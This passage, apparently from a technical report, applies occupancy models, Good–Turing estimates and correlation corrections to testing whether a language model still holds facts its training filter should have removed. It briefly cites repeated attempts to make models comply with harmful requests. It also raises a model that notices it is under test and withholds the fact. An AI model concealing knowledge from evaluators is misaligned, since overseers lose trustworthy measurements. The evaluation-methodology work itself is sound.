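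MacKenzie and Royle (2005), in *Designing occupancy studies*, calculated the best number of visits per site and found that it also depends on how common the species is. With a detection probability of 30%, it rises from 5 visits for a species at 10% of sites to 10 for a species at 90%. Only sites with the species provide information about detection probability, so surveyors looking for a rare species need to visit more sites.

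Surveyors can visit too many sites too few times. Suppose a species occupies 40% of sites, and each visit to an occupied site has a 30% chance of detecting it. With two visits to each of 200 sites, the standard error of the occupancy estimate is 11 percentage points. Five visits to each of 80 sites use the same 400 visits and reduce the error to 7 points.

Surveyors can save effort if they stop visiting a site once they find the species, since more visits cannot change the conclusion that it is there. In one example, MacKenzie and Royle calculate that this reduces the number of visits from 915 to about 578 for the same precision. However, the shorter records contain less information about why the detection probability varies.

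These designs are meant to estimate how common a species is. Data from other sites can help someone interested in a single pond only by improving the estimates of ψ and p. Once those estimates are good enough, lowering the probability of presence at that pond requires more visits that fail to detect the species.

### What the estimates assume

The basic model assumes a site's status doesn't change during the survey, so MacKenzie and colleagues used only the part of the season between each species' first and last calls. Otherwise, they might have treated a toad that had finished breeding as one the volunteers had missed.

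This assumption is harder to satisfy when animals move around. MacKenzie and Royle explain that if animals enter and leave sites at random, the model estimates the share of sites the species *uses* over the whole survey. This share can be close to 100% for a large carnivore even if very few live in the region. *Site occupancy and abundance models for analyzing multiple-visit detection/nondetection data* (Huynh, Schofield and Hwang, 2024) presents a model that includes the proportion of individuals that stay at a site between visits. Simulations in the paper suggest that this model is less biased than conventional ones when some individuals stay and others move.

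Visits also have to be independent. Tyre and colleagues give the example of a birdwatcher who finds a rare bird and then listens harder for it on later visits to the same site. The first success makes the next one more likely, so the visits provide less information than the model assumes.

The detection probability can differ between sites or visits, but the model has to include the differences. If some populations are much easier to find than others and the model ignores that, surveyors will mostly find the easy ones and overestimate p. They will then overestimate the chance that a site with no detections is empty. MacKenzie and Royle note that this makes the estimated share of occupied sites too low.

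Ecologists can correct for measured conditions that affect detection, usually by modeling the log odds of detection as a baseline plus an effect for each condition, such as temperature or search method. They can use a similar equation for ψ, with habitat features as the predictors. Kery (2008) describes the result as two linked logistic regressions. For the spring peepers, models with temperature fitted the records far better than models without it.

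The schedule of visits can create unintended differences in detection probability between sites. For example, weather can cause a difference if an observer makes all the visits to one pond on a warm night and all the visits to another on a cold night. MacKenzie and Royle recommend rotating observers between sites and changing the order of visits. Differences with unknown causes are much harder to correct.

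### False detections and lucky guesses

The basic model treats every detection as proof of presence, but observers can also report a species that isn't there. Several frogs have similar calls, and volunteers vary in skill. Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors*, therefore add a third quantity to the model, the probability f that a visit to a site without the species reports it anyway. Over n visits, the chance of at least one false report is

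1 − (1 − f)^n

If each visit to an empty site has a 2% chance of a false report, 11 visits give a 20% chance of wrongly listing the site as occupied. Repeated visits, which are meant to correct for missed animals, can therefore make the results worse. In simulations where the species occupied 60% of sites and each site was visited five times, a 5% false-report rate raised the basic model's occupancy estimate to about 70%.

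Royle and Link applied their model to birds at 50 stops along a survey route, each visited 11 times. Allowing for false reports reduced the estimated share of stops with song sparrows from 52% to 41%, although the estimated false-report rate was only 1.9%. For the common yellowthroat, the estimate fell from 72% to 36%.

Observers reported ovenbirds at 84% of the stops, but the new model estimated that the birds lived at only 42.5% of them, with a false-report rate of 16.5% per visit. The records alone cannot confirm this correction, because they would be just as probable if ovenbirds lived at every stop and were much easier to detect at some than at others. Royle and Link point out that the ovenbird has a distinctive call, which a trained observer is unlikely to mistake. This makes unequal detection plausible, but the evidence for it comes from knowledge of the bird, not from the survey data.

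Ecologists now use classifiers to identify animals in large collections of recordings. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) describes an occupancy analysis that treats each recording, typically ten minutes long, as one visit. Classifiers can assign high confidence to false detections. In *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026), a location filter removed 517 such detections at a zoo.

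A language model's lucky guess is also a false detection, because the attempt succeeds although the model does not hold the fact. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a very large number of samples gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck, and limits its tests to 32 samples per question. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a fact it doesn't hold, it has a 63% chance of producing the fact at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. A model can also infer a fact it hasn't encoded from other things it knows, and Calderon and colleagues put such facts in a separate category.

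If a model can guess the fact, each failure is also weaker evidence of absence. Suppose a model without the fact guesses it correctly with probability g on each attempt, and a model with the fact succeeds with probability p, including any lucky guesses. The model without the fact then fails n times with probability (1 − g)^n, whereas the basic occupancy model assumes it always fails. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds of presence by (1 − p)/(1 − g) instead of by 1 − p.

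For example, a model might answer a four-option question correctly 40% of the time if it holds the fact and 25% of the time if it does not. A failure multiplies the odds that the model holds the fact by 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. If guessing were impossible, the multiplier would be 0.6. A success multiplies the odds by only 0.4/0.25, or 1.6, so it is far from proof. Evaluators can estimate g by asking the same question of a similar model whose training data certainly lacked the fact. If the fact is too specific to guess, g is close to zero and the original formula works well.

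### Facts as sites, attempts as visits

Evaluators can apply an occupancy model to a language model by treating each fact as a site and each attempt to elicit it as a visit. They choose many facts that the developers' filter should have removed, try to elicit each one several times, and record whether each attempt succeeds. The prior ψ is the share of these facts that the language model holds despite the filter, and p is the chance that one attempt elicits a fact the language model holds.

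Researchers already use parts of this calculation. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) considers how many queries a user needs to extract a passage word for word with a given probability. If each query has a chance q of reproducing the passage, a user needs log(0.05)/log(1 − q) independent queries for a 95% chance of seeing it, the same formula as for the number of visits. The paper's method can closely approximate this number from a single query. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses a related formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, for the chance that a model solves a problem within k attempts, with a different p for each problem. Calderon and colleagues sampled eight answers per question because a single answer could misclassify a fact by chance.

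Suppose the evaluators find from their comparison facts that the model holds 20% of what the filter should have removed, and that the detection probability, the chance that a single attempt elicits a fact the model holds, is 0.1%. If attempts are independent, 1,000 failures reduce the probability that the model holds a given forbidden fact from 20% to about 8%. Reducing it to 1% would take about 3,200 failures. If the detection probability is only 0.01%, 1,000 failures reduce the probability from 20% to just 18%, and reaching 1% would take about 32,000.

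With ten attempts at each comparison fact and a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, a fact the model holds would appear only about 1% of the time. The evaluators would hardly ever see the same fact twice, so they would struggle to tell whether the model holds many facts that are hard to elicit or a few that are easier. To estimate such low detection probabilities, they would need far more attempts at each fact or a better method of elicitation.

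The occupancy model's assumptions require evaluators to test a fixed version of the language model, since an update could add or remove knowledge partway through the search. If they try further training on unrelated text, they should estimate a separate detection probability for the attempts that follow, as ecologists do for searches and for sound recorders.

Facts also differ in how easy they are to elicit, partly because some appear far more often in the training data. Evaluators with access to that data can add the number of times each fact appears to the occupancy model, along with the type of prompt. If they ignore these differences, most of their successes will come from easily elicited facts, and they will treat a failure to elicit an obscure fact as stronger evidence of absence than it is.

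A good filter also makes p hard to estimate, because few facts leak. Ecologists have the same trouble with rare species. Tyre and colleagues had data on 14 frog species at 21 sites, but only two species were detected often enough to compare survey methods. Pellet and Schmidt heard yellow-bellied toads at only 3 of their 27 ponds, and some versions of their model estimated a detection probability of zero, even though the toads had been heard.

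If the only aim is to estimate p, Tyre and colleagues recommend using sites where the species is known to be present. The equivalent for a language model is to test it on facts that the developers deliberately left in the training data and that are as obscure as the forbidden fact is likely to be. These facts cannot be used to estimate ψ, because the filter was not meant to remove them. Evaluators would have to estimate ψ another way, such as by manually checking how many forbidden documents the filter let through.

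## Good–Turing estimates of what has not yet appeared

An occupancy model needs a list of facts to search for, which evaluators who worry about leaks in general may not have. They can instead get the language model to talk about the forbidden subject, collect the forbidden facts it reveals, and use Good–Turing estimates to infer how much has not yet appeared.

### The chance that the next answer is new

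Suppose the evaluators collect 1,000 answers that each reveal one forbidden fact, and 12 of those facts appear in only one answer. The evaluators want to know the missing mass, the total probability of all the facts that have not appeared yet. If f1 is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once and n is the size of the sample, the estimate is

missing mass ≈ f1/n

Here that is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, so about one in 83 further answers should reveal a fact new to the evaluators. Turing and Good devised the estimator while working to break the German navy's Enigma ciphers, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts.

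Leaving out one answer at a time shows why the estimate works. The omitted answer would have been new to someone who had seen the other 999 only if its fact appears exactly once in the whole sample. This is true of 12 answers, or 1.2%. If the answers are independent and come from the same model and prompts, each one is a fair stand-in for a fresh answer that arrives after 999 others.

On average, then, f1/n equals the missing mass after n − 1 answers. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) trace this result to earlier work by Juang and Lo. The missing mass after all n answers is slightly smaller, because the last answer may have revealed something new. The difference averages at most 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points here.

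The estimate gives a total probability, not the number of facts. A missing mass of 1.2% could consist of 12 facts that each turn up once in 1,000 answers, or of 12,000 facts that each turn up once in a million.

### How accurate the estimate is

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) showed in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* that, when samples are independent, the Good–Turing estimate has a worst-case mean squared error of about 0.62/n. For 1,000 answers, that is a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, and no other method can guarantee a typical error below about 1.6 points.

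These figures look bad next to an estimate of 1.2%, but the worst case is a very different kind of sample. It resembles 1,000 draws from about 1,170 equally likely kinds, where the missing mass would be around 43%. For a particular sample, Rajaraman and colleagues' formula for the mean squared error is approximately

(1/n) × [2 × f2/n + (f1/n) × (1 − f1/n)]

where f2 is the number of kinds that appeared exactly twice. If five facts appeared twice in the evaluators' sample, the typical error is about 0.5 percentage points. Treating the errors as roughly normal gives a 95% upper limit of about 2% on the missing mass.

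An estimate of zero also needs an upper limit. If no fact appeared exactly once but five appeared twice, the same calculation gives a typical error of 0.3 percentage points and an upper limit of about 0.5%. If every answer revealed the same single fact, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero. The rule of three still allows other facts a combined probability of up to 0.3%.

Some published limits hold for any distribution, but they can be too loose to use. Rajaraman and colleagues quote one by McAllester and Schapire whose margin of error, at 95% confidence, is more than 200 percentage points for 1,000 answers and about 10 for a million.

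Evaluators can get a usable limit on the missing mass by splitting the sample. They list the facts in the first 500 answers and count how many of the other 500 reveal an unlisted fact. Each of those 500 is an independent attempt with the same chance of success, so the usual confidence limits for a success rate apply. If no answer reveals a new fact, the 95% upper limit is 0.6%, and if nine do, it is about 3.1%. The limit remains valid for the whole sample because the missing mass can only shrink as answers are added.

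Some estimators are modestly more accurate than Good–Turing. Lee and Böhme showed that the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on how many kinds are expected to appear once, twice, three times and so on. They then used a search algorithm to find better combinations of these counts. The resulting estimators had about 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error, so their typical error was about a tenth smaller.

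### How many new kinds further sampling would find

Evaluators may also want to know how many new facts will come out if they keep going. The naturalist Alexander Corbet had the same question in the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reproduce his table and the answer that Good and Toulmin's later method gives:

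118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

The alternating signs come from a short calculation. Take a species that a two-year trip catches λ times on average, and let t be the length of the second trip divided by the length of the first. The chance of missing the species on the first trip and catching it on the second is e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λt)). Written as a series, this equals t times the chance of catching it exactly once on the first trip, minus t² times the chance of catching it exactly twice, plus t³ times the chance of catching it exactly three times, and so on. Adding up these chances over all species gives the expected numbers of species caught once, twice and three times, which Corbet's table estimates. The expected number of new species is therefore about

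t × f1 − t² × f2 + t³ × f3 − …

For a single further observation, t is 1/n and the formula reduces to f1/n, the Good–Turing estimate.

When t is no more than 1, the powers of t stay small and the prediction is good, but for longer trips they grow rapidly. If Corbet had planned four more years instead of two, t would be 2, and the 15 columns of his table would give 8,388 new species. Leaving out the last column would change the answer to minus 188,220.

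In 1976, Efron and Thisted, who used the problem to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew, stabilized the series by multiplying each term by a weight that shrinks quickly for the later columns. The weight for column i is the probability of getting at least i successes in k tries, when each try succeeds with probability 1/(1 + t). With k set to 8, their formula predicts 136 new butterfly species in four years, which is at least believable given 75 in two.

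Orlitsky and colleagues explain why such weights help. Cutting the series off at a fixed column leaves a large error, but the estimate tends to switch between too high and too low as the cutoff moves. Averaging over randomly chosen cutoffs therefore cancels much of the error. Efron and Thisted's formula is one of these *smoothed* estimators, and Orlitsky and colleagues found another choice of weights with a better guarantee.

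They also proved that, without assumptions about how common the unseen kinds are, reliable predictions are possible only up to a t of the order of log n. The result leaves a constant factor open, so it gives the range's growth rate but not its exact size. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so evaluators with 1,000 answers might be able to make reliable predictions about several thousand more, but not about a million.

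*Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) shows how quickly the task gets harder as t grows. For a fixed t above 1, the best achievable squared error, relative to the largest possible number of new kinds, falls roughly as n^(−2/(t+1)). Halving that error takes four times as much data at t = 3 and about a million billion times as much at t = 100.

Predicting further ahead requires an assumption about the rare kinds. Like earlier work, *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) assumes that their probabilities follow a power law. The expected number of new kinds is then about S × ((1 + t)^α − 1), where S is the number of kinds seen so far, t is the size of the new sample divided by the size of the old one, and α can be estimated as f1/S. Suppose 1,000 answers reveal 200 facts, 100 of them once. Then α is 0.5, and the formula predicts about 1,800 new facts in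 the next 100,000 answers. If 120 of the 200 facts had appeared once, it would predict about 3,000. Even if the power law is right, a small change in the sample greatly changes a prediction this far ahead.

### When the search has found nothing

If the evaluators have found no leaked facts, f1 for leaked facts is zero, so the Good–Turing estimate for leaks is also zero. But they can still count the other things the model produced.

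Marcel Böhme applied this idea to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which compares a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds automatically generated inputs to another program, to an ecologist catching animals in a forest. Each input is an animal, and its species is what it makes the program do, such as the path it takes through the code. *Assurance in Software Testing*, another 2018 paper by Böhme, uses this analogy to put an upper limit on the chance of finding a first bug. An input that exposes an error counts as a separate species, even if it takes a familiar path. If no error has appeared so far, any input that exposes one must belong to a new species. So the chance that the next input exposes a bug is at most the chance that it belongs to a new species, which is about f1/n.

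For example, if a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and 40 paths have occurred only once, the chance of new behavior on the next input is about 1 in 25,000, and the chance of a first bug is no higher. The rule of three gives a tighter limit on the chance of a bug, 3 in a million for the same run, without a count of paths. Its limit is lower whenever more than three paths have occurred only once, which is nearly always.

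The count of species is more useful for deciding what to do next. If 20 paths occurred exactly twice, Böhme's formulas predict that another million inputs would reduce the chance of new behavior to about 1 in 68,000. A tester can weigh that improvement against the computing time the extra run needs. Evaluators could similarly sort a language model's 1,000 harmless answers by content. If 300 are unlike any other, about 30% of further answers to the same prompts would contain something new. If only two are, further answers will mostly be repeats, and the evaluators would do better to change the prompts.

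According to Böhme, the estimate requires tests that are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. The tester must also recognize a bug when it occurs, just as evaluators must recognize a paraphrase of the forbidden fact. The estimate also covers only bugs that the fuzzer could trigger. If a fault in a phone app appears only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer cannot simulate a low battery, testing with it gives no evidence about whether that fault exists.

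Many fuzzers violate the first condition by design. They build later inputs from those that reached new code, so the chance of finding a given bug rises as the run continues. Böhme at first reported that the estimates had reasonably low bias in the STADS experiments, which ran an adaptive fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially understate the true risk for adaptive fuzzers. An engineer who relies on them to decide when to stop might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. Evaluators who rewrite their prompts after each promising answer are adapting in the same way.

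Good–Turing can also err in the other direction, because one test may reveal many new things at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe a hypothetical program in which the 100th test enters a long, unexplored stretch of code. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so f1/n rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the *tests* that contain at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, this estimator's median error was one-fifth of Good–Turing's.

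### Counting the theorems a language model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply these tools to language models. Their method, KnowSum, is meant to estimate how much a model knows, including knowledge that its answers have not yet shown. It has five steps:

1. Give the model the same prompt many times.
2. Discard invalid answers by checking them against outside sources.
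3. Group different names for the same thing.
4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Use Efron and Thisted's formula to predict how many new items would appear in t times as many further answers, and add these to the items already seen.

For mathematics, Li and colleagues prompted each model for 20 theorem names, with instructions to aim for variety and include rare ones. They report using this prompt 30,000 times per model and checking the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases. For medicine, they asked 3,000 times for 50 diseases and matched the answers to the Human Disease Ontology, a standard catalog. They set t to 100 throughout. The table gives their results for items with "theorem" in the name and for all human diseases.

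| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| LLaMA-V3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| LLaMA-V3-3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Mistral-7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
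| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

Li and colleagues stress that counting unseen items can change how models rank. ChatGPT-3.5-turbo named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o has the higher estimated total because more of its theorems were rare. They also used KnowSum to estimate how many medical keywords a model could retrieve and how varied its answers to open-ended prompts were. They conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, although in the theorem table seven of the nine models express more than half.

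### What the counts measure

The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is hard to accept as a measure of knowledge. It implies that Claude knows 201 theorems, while the estimate for LLaMA-V3-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, is 1,331. Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini, the three models with the fewest theorems seen, were also among the more capable of the nine.

A better explanation seems to be that KnowSum measures how varied a model's answers to one prompt are. Gemini named the Pythagorean theorem 30,000 times and DeepSeek named it 29,999 times, so they put it in practically every list. Claude named the Pythagorean theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems 4,994 times each, which suggests that it supplied only about 5,000 lists, not 30,000. A model that gives nearly the same list every time will name few theorems, however many it knows. Few of those it names will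 be rare, and the formula's estimate of unnamed theorems depends on the rare ones.

Li and colleagues' tests support this reading. Giving clearer instructions, asking for 20 theorems instead of 10, and using sampling settings that allow more unlikely words each raised both the number seen and the estimated total. None of these changes teaches the model any mathematics, so an estimate of its total knowledge should have stayed about the same. Li and colleagues reasonably describe the better prompts as improving access to the model's knowledge, but this means each total applies to one prompt and one set of sampling settings.

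Errors in checking and counting also matter, because the formula depends heavily on items that appear only a few times. Mistral's most common accepted answers include "List of Theorems" and "Theorem". If a list gives a disease under three names, KnowSum counts it three times, so it no longer looks rare even if no other list mentions it. More broadly, Li and colleagues acknowledge that naming a theorem is different from understanding it.

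### A hundred times further

Setting t to 100 takes KnowSum well outside the range in which such predictions are reliable. With 30,000 lists of 20 theorems, n is 600,000, and its natural logarithm is about 13. Orlitsky and colleagues give an error bound for KnowSum's formula, measuring squared error relative to the largest possible number of new items. By that measure, always guessing half the maximum gives an error of at most 0.25. Leaving aside an unspecified constant factor, the bound for the formula is 0.004 at t = 3, 0.24 at t = 13 and 0.83 at t = 100, so it is no better than the bound for a blind guess long before t reaches 100.

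Even 600,000 overstates the sample size, because theorems in the same list are not independent. Eriksson compares such data to packs of trading cards, where the packs are independent but the cards inside each pack are not. If lists are the proper unit to count, n is 30,000 and its natural logarithm is about 10.

Li and colleagues tested their method by hiding half, two-thirds or three-quarters of the answers and predicting how many theorems appeared only in the hidden part. The predictions were close, which is good evidence that the method works for a t of 1, 2 or 3, but little evidence that it works for a t of 100.

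They chose t = 100 because the estimates level off at around t = 80. The formula would produce this leveling even for a model with an endless supply of rare theorems, so it isn't evidence that the model's knowledge is running out. With k set to 8, as it was for most of the models, each theorem that appeared once adds 7.57 to the estimate at t = 80 and 7.65 at t = 100, and it can never add more than 8. The other weights also approach fixed limits.

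Some of the results contradict each other. Li and colleagues repeated the theorem count with a broader rule that also accepted lemmas, laws, formulas and similar items. The broader total should be at least as large, but it fell from 241 to 203 for DeepSeek and from 515 to 478 for Gemini. Mistral's estimated total is 1,723 for diseases that affect particular parts of the body, but only 1,276 for diseases of every kind. For Qwen, the estimated number of unseen diseases is zero after 763 have appeared, although the catalog lists 11,872. The estimator's terms alternate in sign and can cancel out, so an estimate of zero does not show that no unseen items remain.

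### Why a particular fact can still be there

KnowSum would be more trustworthy with a smaller t and several prompts, but evaluators still could not use it to determine whether a model holds one particular fact. If the model produces the forbidden fact once in ten million answers, removing that fact would change the missing mass by one part in ten million. That change is too small to detect with an estimate based on 1,000 answers that has an error of half a percentage point.

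A fact that the prompts can never bring out contributes nothing to the missing mass. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, make a similar point about AI systems that generate ideas, check them and retrain on the successes. Good–Turing estimates how much is unseen in one batch from the current version of the system, and it may reveal little about what other versions could produce. Ideas outside the range of what the system generates will never appear unless something widens that range. A missing mass near zero may mean that a prompt has little left to bring out, but a different prompt could still produce the missing fact on the first try.

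## Why correlated attempts prove less

When a model fails to produce a fact 1,000 times with one prompt, the prompt may be the problem, and a different one might elicit the fact on the first try. The formula (1 − p)^n doesn't account for this because it treats the detection probability p as one known number. Evaluators rarely know how well a prompt works, and that uncertainty makes long runs of failures much more likely than the formula implies.

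### Independent samples, correlated evidence

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so if evaluators send the same prompt in a new conversation each time, one answer has no influence on the next. Bay and Yearick (2026) checked this in *When More Sampling Hurts*, using a small Llama model that had answered 500 mathematics problems 256 times each in five separate sessions. A problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions, and the correlation due to these changes was only about 0.0007.

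The answers are still correlated as evidence about what the model knows. Suppose the model knows the forbidden fact, and half of the prompts the evaluators might write would elicit it 20% of the time, while the other half never would. The evaluators choose one prompt without knowing which kind it is and run it repeatedly. Their first attempt has a 10% chance of success. If it fails, the prompt is more likely to be a useless one, so the chance of success on the second attempt drops to 8.9%. After ten failures, the chance on the next attempt is 1.9%. Each failure changes what the evaluators should expect from the next attempt, even though no answer affects any other. For someone who already knew the prompt's success rate, the answers would be independent.

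The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures how alike the results of attempts in the same group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If a group consists of all the answers to one prompt, and s is the average success rate across prompts, then

ρ = (variance of the success rates) / (s × (1 − s))

ρ is 0 if every prompt works equally well and 1 if each prompt either always works or never does. In the example above, it is 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11.

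All the attempts at one fact can also form a group, since some facts are harder to bring out than others whatever the prompt. The evaluators have only one forbidden fact, and each prompt has one true success rate for it. The spread of rates represents their uncertainty about those true rates, and they can think of it as the spread among comparable facts and prompts.

### Why averaging over unknown rates matters

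In the two-prompt example, the average success rate is 10%. If the attempts were independent, the chance of 50 straight failures would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The true chance is just over 50%, because a useless prompt fails every time. Unequal success rates always make a run of failures more likely than the average rate suggests.

Let q be a prompt's chance of failing on one attempt, and let Q be the average of q across prompts. For two or more attempts, the curve q^n gets steeper as q rises, so it never dips below the straight line that touches it at Q:

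q^n ≥ Q^n + n × Q^(n−1) × (q − Q)

Now average both sides across all the prompts. The average of q − Q is zero, so the last term disappears, leaving

average of q^n ≥ Q^n

The left side is the true chance of n straight failures, and the right side is what the evaluators get by putting the average success rate into (1 − p)^n. The two are equal only if all prompts have the same rate. Bay and Yearick, who prove the same inequality, call the difference a correlation tax. They add that spreading the rates further apart around the same average can only increase it.

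Evaluators who use the average rate always overstate how strongly their failures support absence, because the likelihood ratio depends on the true chance of n failures.

### How much difference it makes

The size of the error depends on how the rates vary. A common model for this variation is the *beta distribution*, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it gives a ρ of 1/(α + β + 1). The uniform prior used with the rule of three is the beta distribution with α = β = 1.

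If the rates follow a beta distribution and the first k attempts have failed, the chance that the next one also fails is (β + k)/(α + β + k). Multiplying these chances together gives the probability of a whole run of failures. With a mean of 10% and a ρ of 0.1, α is 0.9 and β is 8.1, so the product begins

8.1/9 × 9.1/10 × 10.1/11 × …

With the same mean and a ρ of 0.5, α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, and it begins

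0.9/1 × 1.9/2 × 2.9/3 × …

Both products start at 90%, as they would for independent attempts. But the later factors get closer and closer to 1, especially in the second product, so each new failure is less surprising and provides less evidence.

| Attempts, all failed | Independent | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 48% | 74% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 1.3% | 47% |
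| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.003% | 24% |
| Attempts needed to bring the chance below 5% | 29 | about 220 | about 5 trillion |

With a ρ of 0.5, 1,000 failures reduce the probability that the fact is present from a prior of 50% to 32%. If the attempts were independent, the same failures would reduce it to nearly zero.

### From exponential to power-law decline

If attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail declines exponentially. With a 10% success rate, about seven more attempts halve it, however many have already failed. If success rates instead follow a beta distribution, the chance follows a power law for large n, roughly a constant times n^(−α). Halving it then requires multiplying the number of attempts by 2^(1/α), which is about 2.2 when ρ is 0.1 and 1,024 when ρ is 0.5.

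The change comes from prompts that hardly ever work. After n attempts, a prompt with a success rate well above 1/n would almost certainly have succeeded, so one that fails every time probably has a rate of around 1/n or lower. Under a beta distribution, the share of prompts with such low rates shrinks only as n^(−α). When ρ is 0.1, 1.4% of prompts work less than once in 1,000 attempts. When ρ is 0.5, 49% do, and about a quarter work less than once in a million. The average success rate in that case is still 10% because about 8% of prompts work more than half the time.

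Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in language models. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, they examined repeated attempts by Pythia models at 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to make commercial models comply with 159 harmful requests. As attempts increased, the chance of every attempt failing fell exponentially for each problem or request, but usually fell as a power law when averaged over the whole set. They proved that, under mild conditions, this average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of success rates near zero behaves like the rate raised to the power b − 1.

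Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every harmful request worked on it within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the average decline, and failures fell faster than any power law.

For a forbidden fact, the exponent depends on how many comparable facts are almost impossible to elicit, which is what evaluators find hardest to observe. Schaeffer and colleagues note that sampling cannot distinguish rates below one over the number of samples. They can count how many problems fall in that range, but they must assume a distribution to estimate how the rates vary within it.

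### The undetectable share

A beta distribution gives every prompt some chance of success, however small. Some knowledge may be completely out of reach. The *undetectable share*, u, is the probability that no attempt of the kind being made could find the thing, even if it is present. If attempts are otherwise independent, the chance of n failures when the thing is present is

u + (1 − u)(1 − p)^n

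The second term shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the first never changes. The likelihood ratio therefore can't fall below u.

Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack a fact, and that attempts of this kind can never elicit the fact from 10% of the models that have it. For the other 90%, each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The probability that the fact is absent rises to 70% after 100 failures, 87% after 300 and 90.9% after 1,000. Another million failures would leave it at 90.9%. Among 200 models, 100 with the fact and 100 without, even unlimited attempts would fail on 110, of which 100 lack the fact and 10 have it. Starting from even odds, evaluators could become 99% sure of absence only if the fact were undetectable in about 1% or less of the models that have it.

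Failed searches can support a stronger conclusion of absence when the prior is low. If the evaluators start with a 20% probability that the model holds the fact, and the undetectable share is 10%, failed searches can reduce that probability to no lower than 2.4%.

Gekhman and colleagues found answers in a model's internal activity that did not appear in its samples. The model may have some chance of producing these answers, but if that chance is one in a billion, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail.

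Deliberate concealment can have this effect too. Kaur considers a model that infers it is being tested and then adopts a single policy for the whole evaluation. All the results then depend on that one decision, so they can provide only limited evidence, no matter how many tests evaluators combine. If there is a 10% chance that a model that knows the fact would notice the test and withhold the fact every time, the undetectable share is at least 10%.

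### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians have long dealt with correlated answers, because people in the same household tend to resemble one another. Their standard correction, which Bay and Yearick trace to Leslie Kish, converts n correlated observations into an *effective sample size*:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of the number of successes. For n independent attempts, this is n × s(1 − s). Correlation adds a covariance of ρ × s(1 − s) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of attempts. The total is

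n × s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets, called the *design effect*, is the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent attempts that would estimate the average success rate equally well. As n grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. With a ρ of 0.1, a million attempts estimate that rate no better than ten independent ones.

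It is tempting to put the effective sample size into (1 − p)^n, but this gives the wrong answer for a run of failures.

| 50 failures, average success rate 10% | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Chance of all failures from 0.9^(effective sample size) | 41% | 81% |
| Correct chance for beta-distributed rates | 17% | 63% |

The substitution also implies that when ρ is 0.1, the chance that every attempt fails can never fall below 0.9^10, or 35%. The correct chance keeps falling toward zero, but slowly. Bay and Yearick warn that the formula is exact for the share of attempts that succeed, but the chance of at least one success depends on the whole distribution of rates.

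The substitution makes the failures in this table look like weaker evidence than they are, but in other cases it can make failures look like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose 47% of prompts never work and the rest work 19% of the time. The average is still 10% and ρ is still 0.1, but the chance of 50 failures is now 47%. If instead about 1% of prompts always work and the rest work 9% of the time, the average and ρ are again the same, but the chance of 50 failures is only 0.9%. The results differ because the chance of a long run of failures depends mostly on how many rates are close to zero, and ρ measures only the overall spread of the rates.

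### Correlations in real model outputs

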